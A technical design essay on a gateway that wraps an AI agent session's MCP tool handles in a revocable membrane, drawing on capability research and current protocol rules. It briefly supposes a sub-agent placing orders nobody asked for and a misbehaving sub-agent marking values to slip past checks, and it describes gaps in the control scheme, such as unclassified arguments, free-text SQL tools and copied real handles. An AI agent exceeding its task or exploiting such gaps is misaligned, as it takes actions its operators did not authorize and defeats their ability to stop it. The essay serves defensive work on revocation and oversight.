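# Wrapping an AI agent session's tool handles in a revocable membrane

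## Membranes, tool handles and agent sessions

A revocable membrane is a boundary in a computer system that wraps every reference crossing it, so that a single switch can later disable every reference obtained through it. Computer scientists developed the idea for programs whose objects do not trust one another. It also suits AI agents, which gain access to many things during a job and pass some of that access on, because their operators may need to revoke all of it at once. Membranes around objects are in everyday use, but no published system wraps every handle that passes through a tool gateway for agents. A design for such a system therefore has to draw on the older literature and on what current agent protocols allow.

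### Agents, tools and gateways

An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote, lists the usual parts: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

A tool call turns the model's text into an action. The model writes the name of a tool and some arguments, for instance `add_item` with a basket number and the word "shoes". Software around the model sends the request to the service that provides the tool, then adds the answer to the text the model continues from. Some tools create something that outlasts the call, such as a basket or an open browser, and return an identifier for it. A handle is any value an agent presents to act on a tool or on something a tool created.

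A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of its work. TechInformed's report on the agencies' guidance noted that some agentic systems can create sub-agents. A sub-agent receives authority along with the work. It is given handles, often as plain text in its instructions, and acquires more of its own.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. Its website compares it to a USB-C port. A host application, such as a chat program, runs one client for each tool server it talks to. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a "capability" is a feature that a client or server declares it supports. Below, the word has its meaning from security research, where a capability is a kind of reference.

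A gateway is a proxy between agents and tool servers through which every tool call must pass. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, MCP requests over HTTP have had to carry the method and tool name in their headers since July 2026, so a gateway can route and authorize calls without parsing their contents. Handles travel in the contents, so a gateway must parse those to check handles. One reason to put controls at the gateway is that, as the US National Security Agency observed in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them, and the protocol does not specify how to revoke them.

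### A basket, two browsers and a job

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes an agent that sends several sub-agents to research products. The sub-agents should all fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser. A small version of this case is enough to show most of the difficulties.

A lead agent calls `create_basket`, which returns the string `bsk_7`, and gives that string to two sub-agents. The first opens a browser, `brw_1`, and the second opens another, `brw_2`. The second sub-agent then starts a long checkout, and the server immediately returns `tsk_9`, an identifier the sub-agent can use to check the background job's progress. Then the user closes the conversation, or an operator notices that the second sub-agent is ordering things nobody asked for, and someone wants all four identifiers to stop working.

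Doing this by hand is awkward. The lead agent created the basket but may never have seen the identifiers for the browsers or the job, so possibly no participant has the full list. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool for destroying what they create, but does not require one. The operator also cannot close a session on the server's side, because MCP dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026.

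### Capabilities and access control lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the idea with two Unix commands. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two strings. It must run with the user's right to open any file to turn those strings into files, which is far more than the job needs. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` two open file descriptors. The result is the same, and `cat` could do its work with only those two descriptors.

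An access control list stays with the resource and records who may use it. A name carries no permission, so a checking component compares the requester with the list on each request. *Capability confinement by membranes* (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) stresses a weakness of this approach called the "confused deputy". A server works on behalf of a client but also has rights of its own, so a client can trick it into overwriting a file that only the server may write by naming that file. With capabilities, the client would have to hand over the reference itself, and it cannot hand over one it does not have.

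MCP handles fall somewhere between the two. Alexander advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's identity along with the handle every time, much as Google protects a document with a list of permitted readers even though its ID is visible in the web address. Where a server has no authentication, the handle is a bearer token, and Alexander asks for at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Such a string is nearly a capability, because nobody can forge it by guessing. Checking identity does not help much with the basket, though. If the lead agent, both sub-agents and the user's other conversations all act under the user's login, removing that user from the list cuts off all of them.

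### The caretaker

Suppose for the moment that the basket is an object inside a program and that the lead agent holds a true capability to it. Handing that capability to a sub-agent gives access for good. A caretaker is a forwarder placed in front of one object, with a switch. David Redell described it in 1974, and Miller and Shapiro revived it. In pseudocode:

```
function make_caretaker(target):
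    enabled = true

    function forward(method, args):
        if not enabled: fail("revoked")
        return target.call(method, args)

    function revoke():
        enabled = false

    return forward, revoke
```

The two inner functions share the variable `enabled`. The lead agent keeps `revoke` and gives the sub-agent `forward`, which behaves just like the basket until the lead agent calls `revoke`.

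Miller and Shapiro quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that calls revocation with unforgeable references "infeasible". They respond by distinguishing permission, meaning the direct references a program holds, from authority, meaning the effects it can bring about directly or through others. The sub-agent had permission to use the forwarder, but never the basket. After revocation it keeps that permission but loses its authority over the basket. This matters for language models because an identifier is hard to remove from a model's context, and under this scheme it can stay there.

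The caretaker has a hole, though. Let the basket's `checkout` method return a new object, the job:

```
basket2, revoke = make_caretaker(basket)
job = basket2("checkout", [])

revoke()
basket2("add_item", ["shoes"])   # fails
job("update", [...])             # still works
```

The forwarder returned the job without wrapping it, so the sub-agent holds a direct reference that bypasses the `enabled` check. The sub-agent can still use the job after the basket is revoked. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in a footnote that their caretaker assumes the object behind it does not give its clients direct access to itself. That is a poor assumption for tools that mainly create and return objects.

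### The membrane

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, closes the hole by making the forwarder wrap whatever passes through it. A simplified rendering of the code in that doctoral thesis runs as follows:

```
function make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true

    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x

        function forward(method, args):
            if not enabled: fail("revoked")
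            safe_args = [wrap(a) for each a in args]   # coming in
            result = x.call(method, safe_args)
            return wrap(result)                        # going out

        return forward

    function revoke():
        enabled = false

    return wrap(target), revoke
```

When the sub-agent now calls `checkout`, it gets the job wrapped in its own forwarder, which checks the same `enabled` variable as the basket's forwarder. If the job later returns a receipt object, the receipt gets a forwarder too, and one call to `revoke` disables all three forwarders.

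The membrane must also wrap arguments on the way in, because unwrapped arguments could be used to pass references around it. Suppose the sub-agent passes the basket a `notify` object and asks for a message when the order ships. If `notify` crossed unwrapped, the shop's code could call it directly and include a reference to the job in the message. The sub-agent would then hold a reference that had bypassed the membrane. If `notify` is wrapped, the call goes through the membrane, and the job arrives in a forwarder. This supports Miller's claim that the membrane separates the two sides even if both try to stay connected.

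This effect is called transitive revocation. Cutting one reference also cuts every reference obtained through it, directly or indirectly. The argument that the membrane achieves this is by induction. At the start, a single wrapped reference crosses the boundary. Any further reference can cross only as an argument or a result of a call through an existing forwarder, which wraps it. So every reference that crosses depends on the same switch. (Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs about membranes.) The induction assumes that a program can get a reference only from something it can already reach, a rule Miller and Shapiro state as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An agent with a second route to the shop, such as a password in a file, breaks this rule, and the membrane has no effect on that route.

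Plain data, such as a price or an address, crosses the membrane unwrapped because revoking access can't take back what the sub-agent has already read.

Miller describes the thesis code as secure but not yet practically efficient. Among other omissions, it doesn't unwrap references, so one that goes out and comes back ends up with two forwarders around it, and the original owner no longer recognizes its own object. ezyang's blog post *What is a membrane?* treats removing the wrapper on the return trip as part of the definition of a membrane. However, unwrapping can weaken revocation. Cap'n Proto lets programs call objects in other programs, and its developers note in their C++ code that a client can use returned references to set up long-term connections that revocation will not break. If a sub-agent fetches a voucher object from the shop and attaches it to the basket, the basket receives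 the original voucher and keeps it after revocation. The developers think unwrapping is usually what people want, since many interfaces depend on recognizing an object when it comes back.

### Membranes in use

Cap'n Proto's Haskell library provides a revocable membrane through one function, `makeRevocable`, documented in Hackage's *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke*. It takes a capability and returns a wrapped version of it and a revoke action. The wrapped version forwards every call until someone runs the action; afterwards all calls across the membrane return errors, whichever side makes them. According to the documentation, this cuts off the entire graph of objects reached through the original capability. `makeRevocable` is built on a more general membrane, whose source on Hackage labels each call as going in or out and lets a policy function decide what happens to it.

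People use membranes for revocation in ordinary server work. In *Object capabilities and disposal when trying to log out users from a server*, Diago (2020) asked the Cap'n Proto mailing list how to log out all users without stopping the server. Kenton Varda, the project's lead developer, recommended a membrane because it also covers the objects that users obtained after logging in. Replying to Reeve's *Correctly revoking capabilities holding onto resources* (2023), however, Varda explained that revocation in the C++ version takes effect asynchronously, so other queued work can run after revocation is ordered but before access ends.

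In a comment on ezyang's post, Miller claims the term "membrane" but traces the concept to the design of KeySAFE, a secure operating system that Susan Rajunas documented in 1989. Jaradin and colleagues used the term differently. Their membrane is an execution context with a set of permitted references attached, and it does not wrap anything. Code running in it can use a reference only if the reference is both in the program's scope and in the set, and an explicit export operation adds references to the set. They wanted to keep untrusted code away from things it should not touch, but they admitted that separating the naming of a thing from the right to use it makes confused deputies possible again. They mentioned wrapping membranes as an alternative without that fault, but no detailed design existed until Miller's thesis supplied one the following year.

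There is some disagreement about how far revocation goes beyond ordinary access control. In Karp's *Delegation technologies* (2026), a mailing-list discussion prompted by work on delegating authority to AI agents, Miller remarked that "revocation is temporal attenuation". Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds, such as read access without write access; a revocable reference passes on full authority for less time. Chris Hibbert objected that in the systems he had used, attenuation was trivial but revocation took work, since somebody has to write a different wrapper and maintain the switch. Both can be right, and Hibbert's point supports building the switch once, in shared infrastructure such as a gateway. Matt Rice doubted that even this would be simple, because moving revocation into the system changes its complications and may add new ones, such as a need for some things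 to be irrevocable.

In the same discussion, Miller says his colleague Kris Kowal emphasizes full transitive revocation, which is arguably easier for users to understand, while Miller prefers selective revocation. The membrane above uses full revocation. Stopping the second sub-agent but not the first would require a separate membrane for each, or a record of which reference came from which (a derivation tree).

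### Handles that are only strings

The pseudocode line `if x is plain data: return x` is harmless among objects but does a good deal of harm at an MCP gateway. According to Alexander, the protocol treats a handle as just a string in a tool result, indistinguishable from any other tool data. A membrane copied directly from the thesis would therefore let `bsk_7`, `brw_1`, `brw_2` and `tsk_9` through unwrapped. A contributor to *Conundrum*, a thread on the Spritely Institute's forum, raised the same problem with web interfaces. If a service returns a token for future requests and the membrane does not recognize it as a credential, the token keeps working after revocation.

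A gateway has one advantage over that case. If the agents have no other route to the tool servers, they can only use a string by sending it back through the gateway, which can refuse all calls from a session that has ended. That would stop both sub-agents from using the basket, though the checkout behind `tsk_9` may well keep running on the server. But if someone used `bsk_7` in another session under the same login, the server would still accept it, and Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs, copy-paste buffers and sub-agent prompts. To revoke the handle itself, the gateway has to know which strings are handles and which session each belongs to.

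## Defining the session and listing what it can act through

A gateway needs a definition of a session before it can record which session a handle belongs to. MCP has not provided one since its revision of 28 July 2026, so the gateway has to determine when a session starts, which agents belong to it and when it ends.

### The sessions MCP removed

Under the previous revision, a client began with a handshake, and the server could reply with an identifier in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which the client then repeated on every later request. The handshake was mandatory, but the identifier was optional (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). The changelog lists both as removed (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it.

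The old session identifier would have been a poor basis for revocation. In the proposal to remove sessions, Alexander reports that clients never agreed on what a session covered. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop programs and code editors opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Clients also had no convention for whether a sub-agent shared its parent's session. Ending a session would therefore have cut off a single call in ChatGPT but every open conversation in most desktop programs.

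Developers ran into this problem. *MCP tool calls should include composerId in _meta*, a request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, quotes a complaint that all chat tabs in one running copy of the editor sent the same session identifier, so the server could not tell them apart. In *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from before the revision, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had stopped returning the identifier on tool calls. A developer in the thread then found that the web version was returning it again, but the iPhone and Mac versions were not.

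Alexander's other main objection is that a session gives exactly one scope to everything in it. If the two sub-agents share the lead agent's session, they share the basket, as intended, but also compete for one browser. If each has its own session, they get separate browsers and separate baskets. (Sessions also kept clients from reusing lists of tools, since a server could vary the list by session.)

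To find out who would be affected, Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. In 90.0% the application never referred to a session identifier, and another 6.3% contained only standard connection code that handled one. Another 2.5% kept application state under the identifier, 0.7% were proxies or gateways that used it to route requests, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The survey counts code repositories, not traffic, and omits private servers, so it doesn't show how many users relied on sessions. It does suggest that the removal would require little work from most server authors. Gateways that started a separate server process for each session were affected most, and Alexander suggests that they identify clients by the authenticated user, a cookie or a header issued by the gateway instead. A gateway that revokes sessions needs a similar replacement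 for the session identifier.

### Handles instead of sessions

Servers that need to remember something between calls now create handles such as `bsk_7`, which they usually return both in a data field and in a sentence for the model. MCP has no data type for handles and no method for listing or revoking them. It also has no official test suite for them, according to *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores* in the documentation of mcpkit, a software toolkit for MCP. Alexander leaves open a later proposal that would label a result field as a handle, partly so that orchestrating software could find live state and clean it up. A gateway would also benefit from this label, because without it the gateway has to identify handles from field names, tool descriptions or an operator's configuration.

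Handles also outlast the conversation because they are stored in the transcript. When a user reopens a saved chat on another device, the model sees them again. Alexander counts this as an advantage, because almost no client could resume an old session. But it complicates revocation, because a user can close a conversation in the morning and reopen it in the afternoon, and the model can then present `bsk_7` again.

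*MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) shows in code how a server can follow Alexander's advice to check the caller's identity along with the handle. The tool that creates a cart stores it under the caller's identity, and every later tool looks it up by both the cart's identifier and the caller's identity. The server returns the same "not found or unavailable" message whether a cart doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so callers can't use the error to discover other people's carts.

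If a server has no identity to check, the long random handle that Alexander asks for must also contain nothing predictable, such as a user name or date. Alexander notes that even before handles, MCP's Python toolkit found sessions by their identifier alone, so anyone with a valid login and a leaked identifier could take over another user's session. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, warns that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk from one layer to another.

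These measures keep strangers out, but the second sub-agent acts under the user's own login and would still get through. The gateway must therefore also check whether the session is still live.

### The session record

A session record is the gateway's own entry for one agent session. MCP defines no such record, so the layout below is a design, filled in for the basket example at the moment before the cut:

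```
session:      ses_41
status:       live
epoch:        1
expires:      18:00
principals:   the user; the chat application acting for the user
agents:       lead
              sub-agent 1   started by lead
              sub-agent 2   started by lead
handles:      bsk_7   shop server      returned to lead
              brw_1   browser server   returned to sub-agent 1
              brw_2   browser server   returned to sub-agent 2
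tasks:        tsk_9   shop server      returned to sub-agent 2
credentials:  access token for the shop
outside:      links, processes, scheduled jobs, webhooks
```

The principals are the people and programs on whose behalf the session acts. The epoch is a counter, and each handle is valid only for the epoch in which the gateway issued it. Raising the counter therefore invalidates every existing handle without a search through the list. The list is still useful for cleanup, because it shows which servers hold something that the gateway should send a request to destroy.

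The record shows which agent was first given a handle, but other agents may also have it. When the lead agent pastes `bsk_7` into a sub-agent's instructions, nothing passes through the gateway, so the gateway can't detect the transfer until the sub-agent first uses the string. This doesn't matter for ending a whole session, because all three agents depend on the same status and epoch.

The gateway's ability to match each request to a record is very important, but the new headers name only the operation, not the caller. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* concludes that an agent's identity has to come from outside the protocol, such as from a verified token or a certificate issued by the platform. Some hosts supply a hint. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT has attached an anonymized conversation identifier to tool calls since January 2026, and OpenAI's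 *Reference* describes it as a way to correlate calls. This identifier would suit a gateway that serves only ChatGPT and trusts it, but it is weaker if other clients can set the same field to any value. It also identifies a conversation, not the agents within it.

A sturdier arrangement would have the host explicitly open a session at the gateway and receive a secret key for each agent. The host's software, not the model, would attach the key to every request, so the model could neither omit it nor copy it into a chat log. The session would end when the host closed it, someone revoked it or it expired.

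### What a session can act through

A session accumulates more than handles. The table assumes that agents can reach tool servers only through the gateway. The basket story doesn't contain every kind of item, so some entries in the last column are things the shop might plausibly add.

| Means of acting | Can the gateway see it? | Can the gateway cut it? | Basket example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Yes, in the header and contents | Yes, by refusing calls | `create_basket`, `add_item`, `checkout` |
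| Server-minted handles | Yes, but without a label | Yes, for calls through the gateway; the server still accepts them | `bsk_7`, `brw_1`, `brw_2` |
| Task identifiers | Yes, with a label | It can block access to the task; the server decides whether the work stops | `tsk_9` |
| Resource addresses (data that a server offers for reading) | Yes, when an agent reads them through MCP | Yes, for those reads; not for ordinary web access | The shop's catalogue |
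| Saved request state | Yes, in a named field, though it can't interpret it | Yes, by refusing the retry | A checkout waiting for the user to confirm the total |
| OAuth tokens (credentials that grant an application limited access) | Only those that it holds or forwards | It can stop using them; ending them elsewhere is up to the issuer | The access token for the shop |
| Pre-signed links (web addresses with permission built in) | When they pass through, but not when someone opens them | No; they work until they expire or the issuer withdraws them | A download link for the invoice |
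| Child processes | Only those that it started | It can stop its own; the host must stop the rest | The browser programs behind `brw_1` and `brw_2` |
| Scheduled jobs | The call that creates one, but not later runs | Only if the server offers a way to delete them | A weekly repeat order |
| Webhooks (messages that a server sends to a web address when something happens) | The subscription, but not the deliveries | Only by cancelling the subscription at the server | Order updates sent to an outside address |

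Gateways already control access to tools by name. In *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, Posta (2026) describes how the gateway agentgateway removes forbidden tools from the list an agent receives and rejects calls to them. Checking only a request's header is unsafe. In Posta's example, the header names a harmless tool, `echo`, while the body calls `printEnv`, which would expose the server's secrets. Agentgateway compares the two and rejects the request. Removing a tool from the list is not enough to revoke it, because an agent may have kept an earlier copy of the list.

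Task identifiers are easier to spot than other handles. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires servers to mark any result that contains one, and clients to put the identifier in a header when they later ask about the task over HTTP. The gateway must record each identifier as it passes, because it can't ask the server for a list later. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol dropped that method because servers could not scope it safely without sessions. Clients can also subscribe to a task and have the result pushed to them, so to revoke access the gateway must close any open stream as well as refuse new requests. An operator who wants no tasks could have the gateway delete the client's declaration of support for them, since a server must not return a task without it.

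Task identifiers are also poorly protected. In *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), the security firm Mindgard found that the published extension never requires a server to check who is asking about a task. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the extension included that requirement, and Mindgard thinks it was dropped by accident. On a server that follows only the published text, anyone holding `tsk_9` could read the job's result, supply input it needs or request its cancellation. Nothing ties a task's lifetime to the credential that started it either, so the checkout may continue after the shop token is withdrawn.

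When a server needs an answer from the user partway through a call, it returns its question with an opaque string that holds the saved request state. The client then repeats the call with the answer and the same string. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers bind the string to the user, the original request and a short expiry time, but notes that these measures don't make the string single-use. Another session under the same login could repeat the call before the string expires, unless the gateway records which session received it.

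Child processes can be the easiest to end completely. Alexander observes that the most common stateful servers today run as local programs and keep their state as long as the process runs. If the gateway started a separate browser server for this session, stopping that process closes both browsers, no matter which strings the sub-agents still have.

Links and webhooks are much harder, because the gateway handles their setup but not their later use. According to OpenAI's reference, ChatGPT passes a file to a tool by sending a temporary download address. This gives the server authority from the session that it can use without another MCP call. Smithery, an intermediary between MCP servers and their users, similarly forwards a request to subscribe to a webhook, and the server then sends events straight to the subscriber. Smithery identifies a subscription by its owner, delivery address, event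 name and parameters, so a gateway should save these values if it needs to cancel the subscription later.

An agent can create such a subscription without anyone planning for it. JFrog's *Manage Webhooks with MCP* describes tools that create them on request, using the same subscription system as the company's website, so the subscriptions presumably remain after the conversation closes. Such subscriptions may soon be more common, because an events extension, dated October 2026, is now among the Model Context Protocol's final proposals. If a server has no way to cancel a webhook, link or scheduled job, the gateway's only reliable option is to block the tool that creates it.

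### The goal of revocation

A session's authority consists of whatever the gateway granted at the start, everything its agents obtained by using that authority, and everything they passed on. In the example, it includes all four identifiers, the session's token for the shop, and any repeat order the second sub-agent set up. It does not include the user's own login, so the user can still open the shop's website and buy the shoes.

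If someone copies `bsk_7` into a new conversation after the cut, any call that uses it should fail, even though the same user is logged in. The new session can get its own access to the basket, for instance through a tool that lists the user's baskets. A repeat order that runs next Monday counts as a new call and should fail too. The checkout behind `tsk_9` is a separate problem, because the server accepted it before the cut and can finish it without any further call.

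The goal is therefore that once the gateway ends the session, no new call succeeds using authority from that session, whoever makes the call and whichever route it takes.

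## Replacing handles at the gateway

The gateway can meet that goal by keeping the real handles and giving the agent aliases, which are substitute values that work only through the gateway. The agent holds `gw_k3v9` instead of `bsk_7`, and the gateway translates between the two. An alias stands in for a string just as the membrane's forwarder stands in for an object. The algorithm below is a design that combines Miller's membrane with MCP's current rules.

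### The algorithm

For every tool, the gateway needs a list of which result fields contain handles and which arguments accept them. We assume for now that the operator has written this list in a catalog. The gateway also keeps a table with one row per alias.

```
function on_call(key, server, tool, args):
    session = session of the agent that owns key    # fail if none
    if session.status is not "live": fail
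    parent = none
    for each argument that the catalog lists as a handle:
        row = the row whose alias is argument.value # fail if none
        if row.session != session: fail
        if row.epoch != session.epoch: fail
        if row.server != server: fail
        if tool is not in row.permitted: fail
        argument.value = row.real
        parent = row.alias
    forward the call; remember its session, epoch and parent

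function on_result(call, result):
    if call.epoch != call.session.epoch:
        save any new handles for cleanup; withhold the result
    for each field that the catalog lists as a handle:
        row = existing row for the same session, epoch,
              server, kind and real handle
        if there is none:
            row = new row with a random alias and call.parent
        field.value = row.alias
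    replace the session's other known handles in the text
    return result

function revoke(session):
    session.status = "ended"
    session.epoch = session.epoch + 1
```

The `key` is the secret that the host attaches to each agent's requests, so it identifies both the caller and the session. An alias is useless without a key from the same session, so an alias copied into a chat log is harmless. Aliases should still be random, because otherwise the first sub-agent could guess the alias of the second one's browser.

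Revocation changes two values in the session record but does not change the table. An operator can also raise the epoch while keeping the session live. The agents then lose every handle they hold but can continue with new ones.

Without the server check, a malicious tool server could offer a tool with a `basket_id` argument, and the gateway would translate the alias and give that server the shop's real handle.

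### One basket from creation to revocation

The lead agent calls `create_basket`, which takes no handle, so the gateway checks only the key and the session's status. The shop returns the identifier twice, once in a sentence and once in a data field:

```
{ "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Created basket bsk_7" }],
  "structuredContent": { "basket_id": "bsk_7" } }
```

The gateway adds a row and passes on this version:

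```
{ "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Created basket gw_k3v9" }],
  "structuredContent": { "basket_id": "gw_k3v9" } }
```

The lead agent pastes `gw_k3v9` into both sub-agents' instructions. When the first sub-agent adds shoes, the gateway receives the first of these calls and forwards the second:

```
{ "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": { "basket_id": "gw_k3v9", "sku": "shoes" } }

{ "name": "add_item",
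  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_7", "sku": "shoes" } }
```

The shop returns "Added shoes to bsk_7 (1 item)" with no data field. The gateway can still replace the handle because the table already contains `bsk_7`, so the gateway can find it in the sentence by exact match.

The second sub-agent then calls `checkout` with the same alias, and the shop starts a background job:

```
{ "resultType": "task", "taskId": "tsk_9", "status": "working",
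  "ttlMs": 3600000, "pollIntervalMs": 5000, ... }
```

The gateway replaces `tsk_9` too. The table now has these two rows for the shop:

| Alias | Real handle | Server | Session | Epoch | Permitted operations | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gw_k3v9` | `bsk_7` (basket) | shop | `ses_41` | 1 | `add_item`, `checkout` | none |
| `gw_p8tz` | `tsk_9` (task) | shop | `ses_41` | 1 | `tasks/get`, `tasks/update`, `tasks/cancel` | `gw_k3v9` |

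When the operator ends the session, its epoch becomes 2. If a sub-agent tries `add_item` with `gw_k3v9` again, the gateway refuses because the session has ended. If the user pastes `gw_k3v9` into a new conversation and the agent there tries it, the gateway refuses because the alias's row belongs to a different session. If that agent tries `bsk_7` itself, the gateway refuses because no row has that alias. The shop receives none of these calls. If the agent lists the user's baskets instead, the gateway issues it a new alias for `bsk_7`.

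Alexander recommends that servers return a clear error when a handle has expired, so that the model can create a replacement instead of retrying, as it tends to after a vague error. The gateway can do this inside a live session with a message such as "unknown or expired basket; list or create one". An alias from another session should produce the same message, as in Madabhushi's cart code.

### Keeping one alias per handle

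The gateway looks for an existing row before making a new one because servers repeat their handles. If `bsk_7` came back under a different alias in every reply, the model could not tell that two sub-agents were filling the same basket. Similarly, a client that subscribes to updates about a task matches each notification to the task by its identifier, so a new alias would look like a different task. Miller's simplified membrane has a similar fault when it puts a second forwarder around a returning object.

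An object should keep the same alias only within one session and one epoch. Suppose an operator raises the epoch but leaves the session open, and an agent lists the baskets again. If the gateway reused `gw_k3v9` and updated its row, every old copy of that alias would start working again. The lookup also needs the server and the kind of object, because a shop may well have both a basket 7 and an order 7.

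Sharing an alias is a problem when two sub-agents need different rights over the same basket. Each row has only one list of permitted operations, so the gateway would need a separate alias for each agent or a separate record of each agent's rights.

### Recognizing handles

All of this depends on the catalog, and MCP gives the gateway little help in writing one. There are three plausible ways to recognize a handle:

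| Method | Who supplies it | Works for | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema annotation | The server's author | Fields the author marked | Unmarked fields and handles in sentences |
| Hand-written catalog | The gateway's operator | Any known field, whatever its name | New or changed tools |
| Pattern matching | The operator or gateway vendor | Strings with a distinctive form, even in sentences | Plain numbers and common formats |

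Annotations would be the neatest solution. As an alternative to labelling the result field, Alexander suggests a shared definition that both the output of `create_basket` and the input of `add_item` refer to. A shared definition would suit a gateway better because it connects the place where a handle appears with the places that accept it. The technical obstacles are small. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, tool schemas may now use any keyword from the current JSON Schema standard. MCP also already has one such annotation, `x-mcp-header`, which marks a parameter for copying into a header. According to the proposal that introduced it, ordinary schema checkers ignore such unknown keywords, so servers could start marking handles without breaking anything. But a gateway cannot rely on a dishonest server to mark its own handles.

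A catalog takes work to compile, but it can cover handles with inconsistent names. In the cart interface of UCP, a shopping protocol whose operations map to MCP tools, responses contain the handle as `cart.id`, while requests to read, update or cancel a cart take it as `id`. A rule that looked for names ending in `_id` would miss both, but an operator who has read the documentation can record in two lines of the catalog that both fields hold the same handle.

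Catalogs go out of date when a server changes its tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes a detector that compares each tool's schema with a stored copy. It raises a critical alert for a new required parameter but only a warning for a new optional one. For a membrane, the optional one is just as serious, because it may accept a handle. The gateway should suspend a changed tool until someone has updated its catalog entry.

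Pattern matching works best on secrets that issuers make easy to recognize. In one example from Microsoft's draft, the gateway replaces a key beginning with `sk-proj-` in a tool's response with a redaction mark. Basket handles with the prefix `bsk_` would be equally easy to match. But Alexander's examples of existing handles include GitHub pull request numbers, and a pattern that matched pull request number 7 would also match a 7 in a quantity or price.

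Numeric handles cause a second problem. If a tool's schema requires an integer, a client may refuse to send `gw_k3v9`. The gateway must then either change the type in the tool description it gives the agent or issue integer aliases. It should also not replace numbers that appear in sentences, so the agent will sometimes see a real handle.

The most workable combination is probably a catalog for data fields, exact matching for known handles in text, and patterns only to flag strings the catalog may have missed.

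### Rejecting unknown handles

Some real handles will reach the agent whatever the gateway does. This is tolerable if the gateway rejects every handle argument that is not one of its own aliases. If it forwarded strings it didn't recognize, someone could copy `bsk_7` from a shop email into a new conversation after the cut, and the call would succeed even if the gateway itself had never exposed a real handle.

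Checking arguments is also easier than cleaning results, because a tool's input schema normally names its arguments in advance, while a server can mention a handle anywhere in a page of text. If the gateway fails to replace a handle in a result, the agent's next call fails and the operator notices the gap in the catalog, but everything appears to work if the gateway wrongly forwards a real handle.

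This reasoning assumes that the catalog covers every tool argument. An operator who overlooks `basket_id` on one rarely used tool leaves a way around the membrane. The catalog should therefore classify each argument as a handle or data, and the gateway should block any tool with an unclassified argument. The gateway should also remove arguments that the schema doesn't list, as Microsoft requires of a related component that checks agents' identities.

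Hiding real handles is still worthwhile as a second line of defense. It matters most when an agent might have another route to the server, particularly if the server has no authentication and accepts `bsk_7` from anyone.

FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, applies a version of the strict rule on the server. Later calls fail if they use an identifier that its `create_session` tool never issued to that user, and an `end_session` tool permanently retires an identifier. Like other checks on the user's identity, this doesn't separate two conversations under the same login.

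### What strict checking breaks

Users sometimes type identifiers themselves. If someone writes "add socks to bsk_7", the model will pass on `bsk_7` and the gateway will reject it. The gateway cannot make an exception for values the model marks as user-supplied, because a misbehaving sub-agent could mark values the same way. Instead, the agent can call a listing tool first, so that the basket enters the session's table in the ordinary way, or the host application can send the identifier to the gateway when the user enters it, without involving the model.

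Search arguments are harder because any word in them might be a handle. A search for `gw_k3v9` finds nothing unless the gateway translates aliases inside free text. The gateway can do that, but it can't reject every word it doesn't recognize. Some tools also accept whole programs in a text argument. Model Context Protocol's documentation gives `execute_sql` as an example, and a database query can name any record that the tool's own credentials can reach. Permission to call such a tool is permission to use everything its credentials allow, so replacing handles adds almost no protection, and the gateway has to revoke access by refusing calls to the tool.

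Tools that accept any web address have the same weakness. A browser tool could open a shop page whose address contains the real basket number, or a pre-signed link from an old email. The operator could restrict the tool to a list of approved sites, or treat links as handles and accept only those that another tool returned during the session. Either restriction would make a general research agent much less useful.

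Some servers use no handle. FastMCP also offers storage with a separate compartment for each user, which the server selects based on the login. The compartment doesn't appear in the tool's arguments, so the gateway has nothing to replace. The gateway can stop the old session from calling the tool, but a later session under the same login can access whatever the old one stored.

### Task identifiers and copied headers

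MCP copies parts of a request into HTTP headers, so a gateway that changes only the body creates a mismatch. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers that process the body to compare it with the headers and to reject mismatched requests with error code -32020.

For example, when the second sub-agent sends a task request to ask about its checkout, its client puts `gw_p8tz` in both the body and the `Mcp-Name` header. The gateway must change both to `tsk_9`. The header matters even if the server is lenient about it, because load balancers are meant to use it under the Model Context Protocol to find the copy of the server that holds the task.

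The gateway also has to translate the task identifiers in the list that a client sends when it subscribes to updates, in the server's acknowledgement of that list, and in every notification. Once the checkout finishes, the answer to a `tasks/get` request contains whatever `checkout` would have returned directly, such as a receipt with an order number. The gateway must apply the catalog entry for `checkout` to that answer, so the task's row should record which tool created the task. After revocation, the gateway can answer `tasks/get` with the standard error for an unknown task, which clients should already be able to handle.

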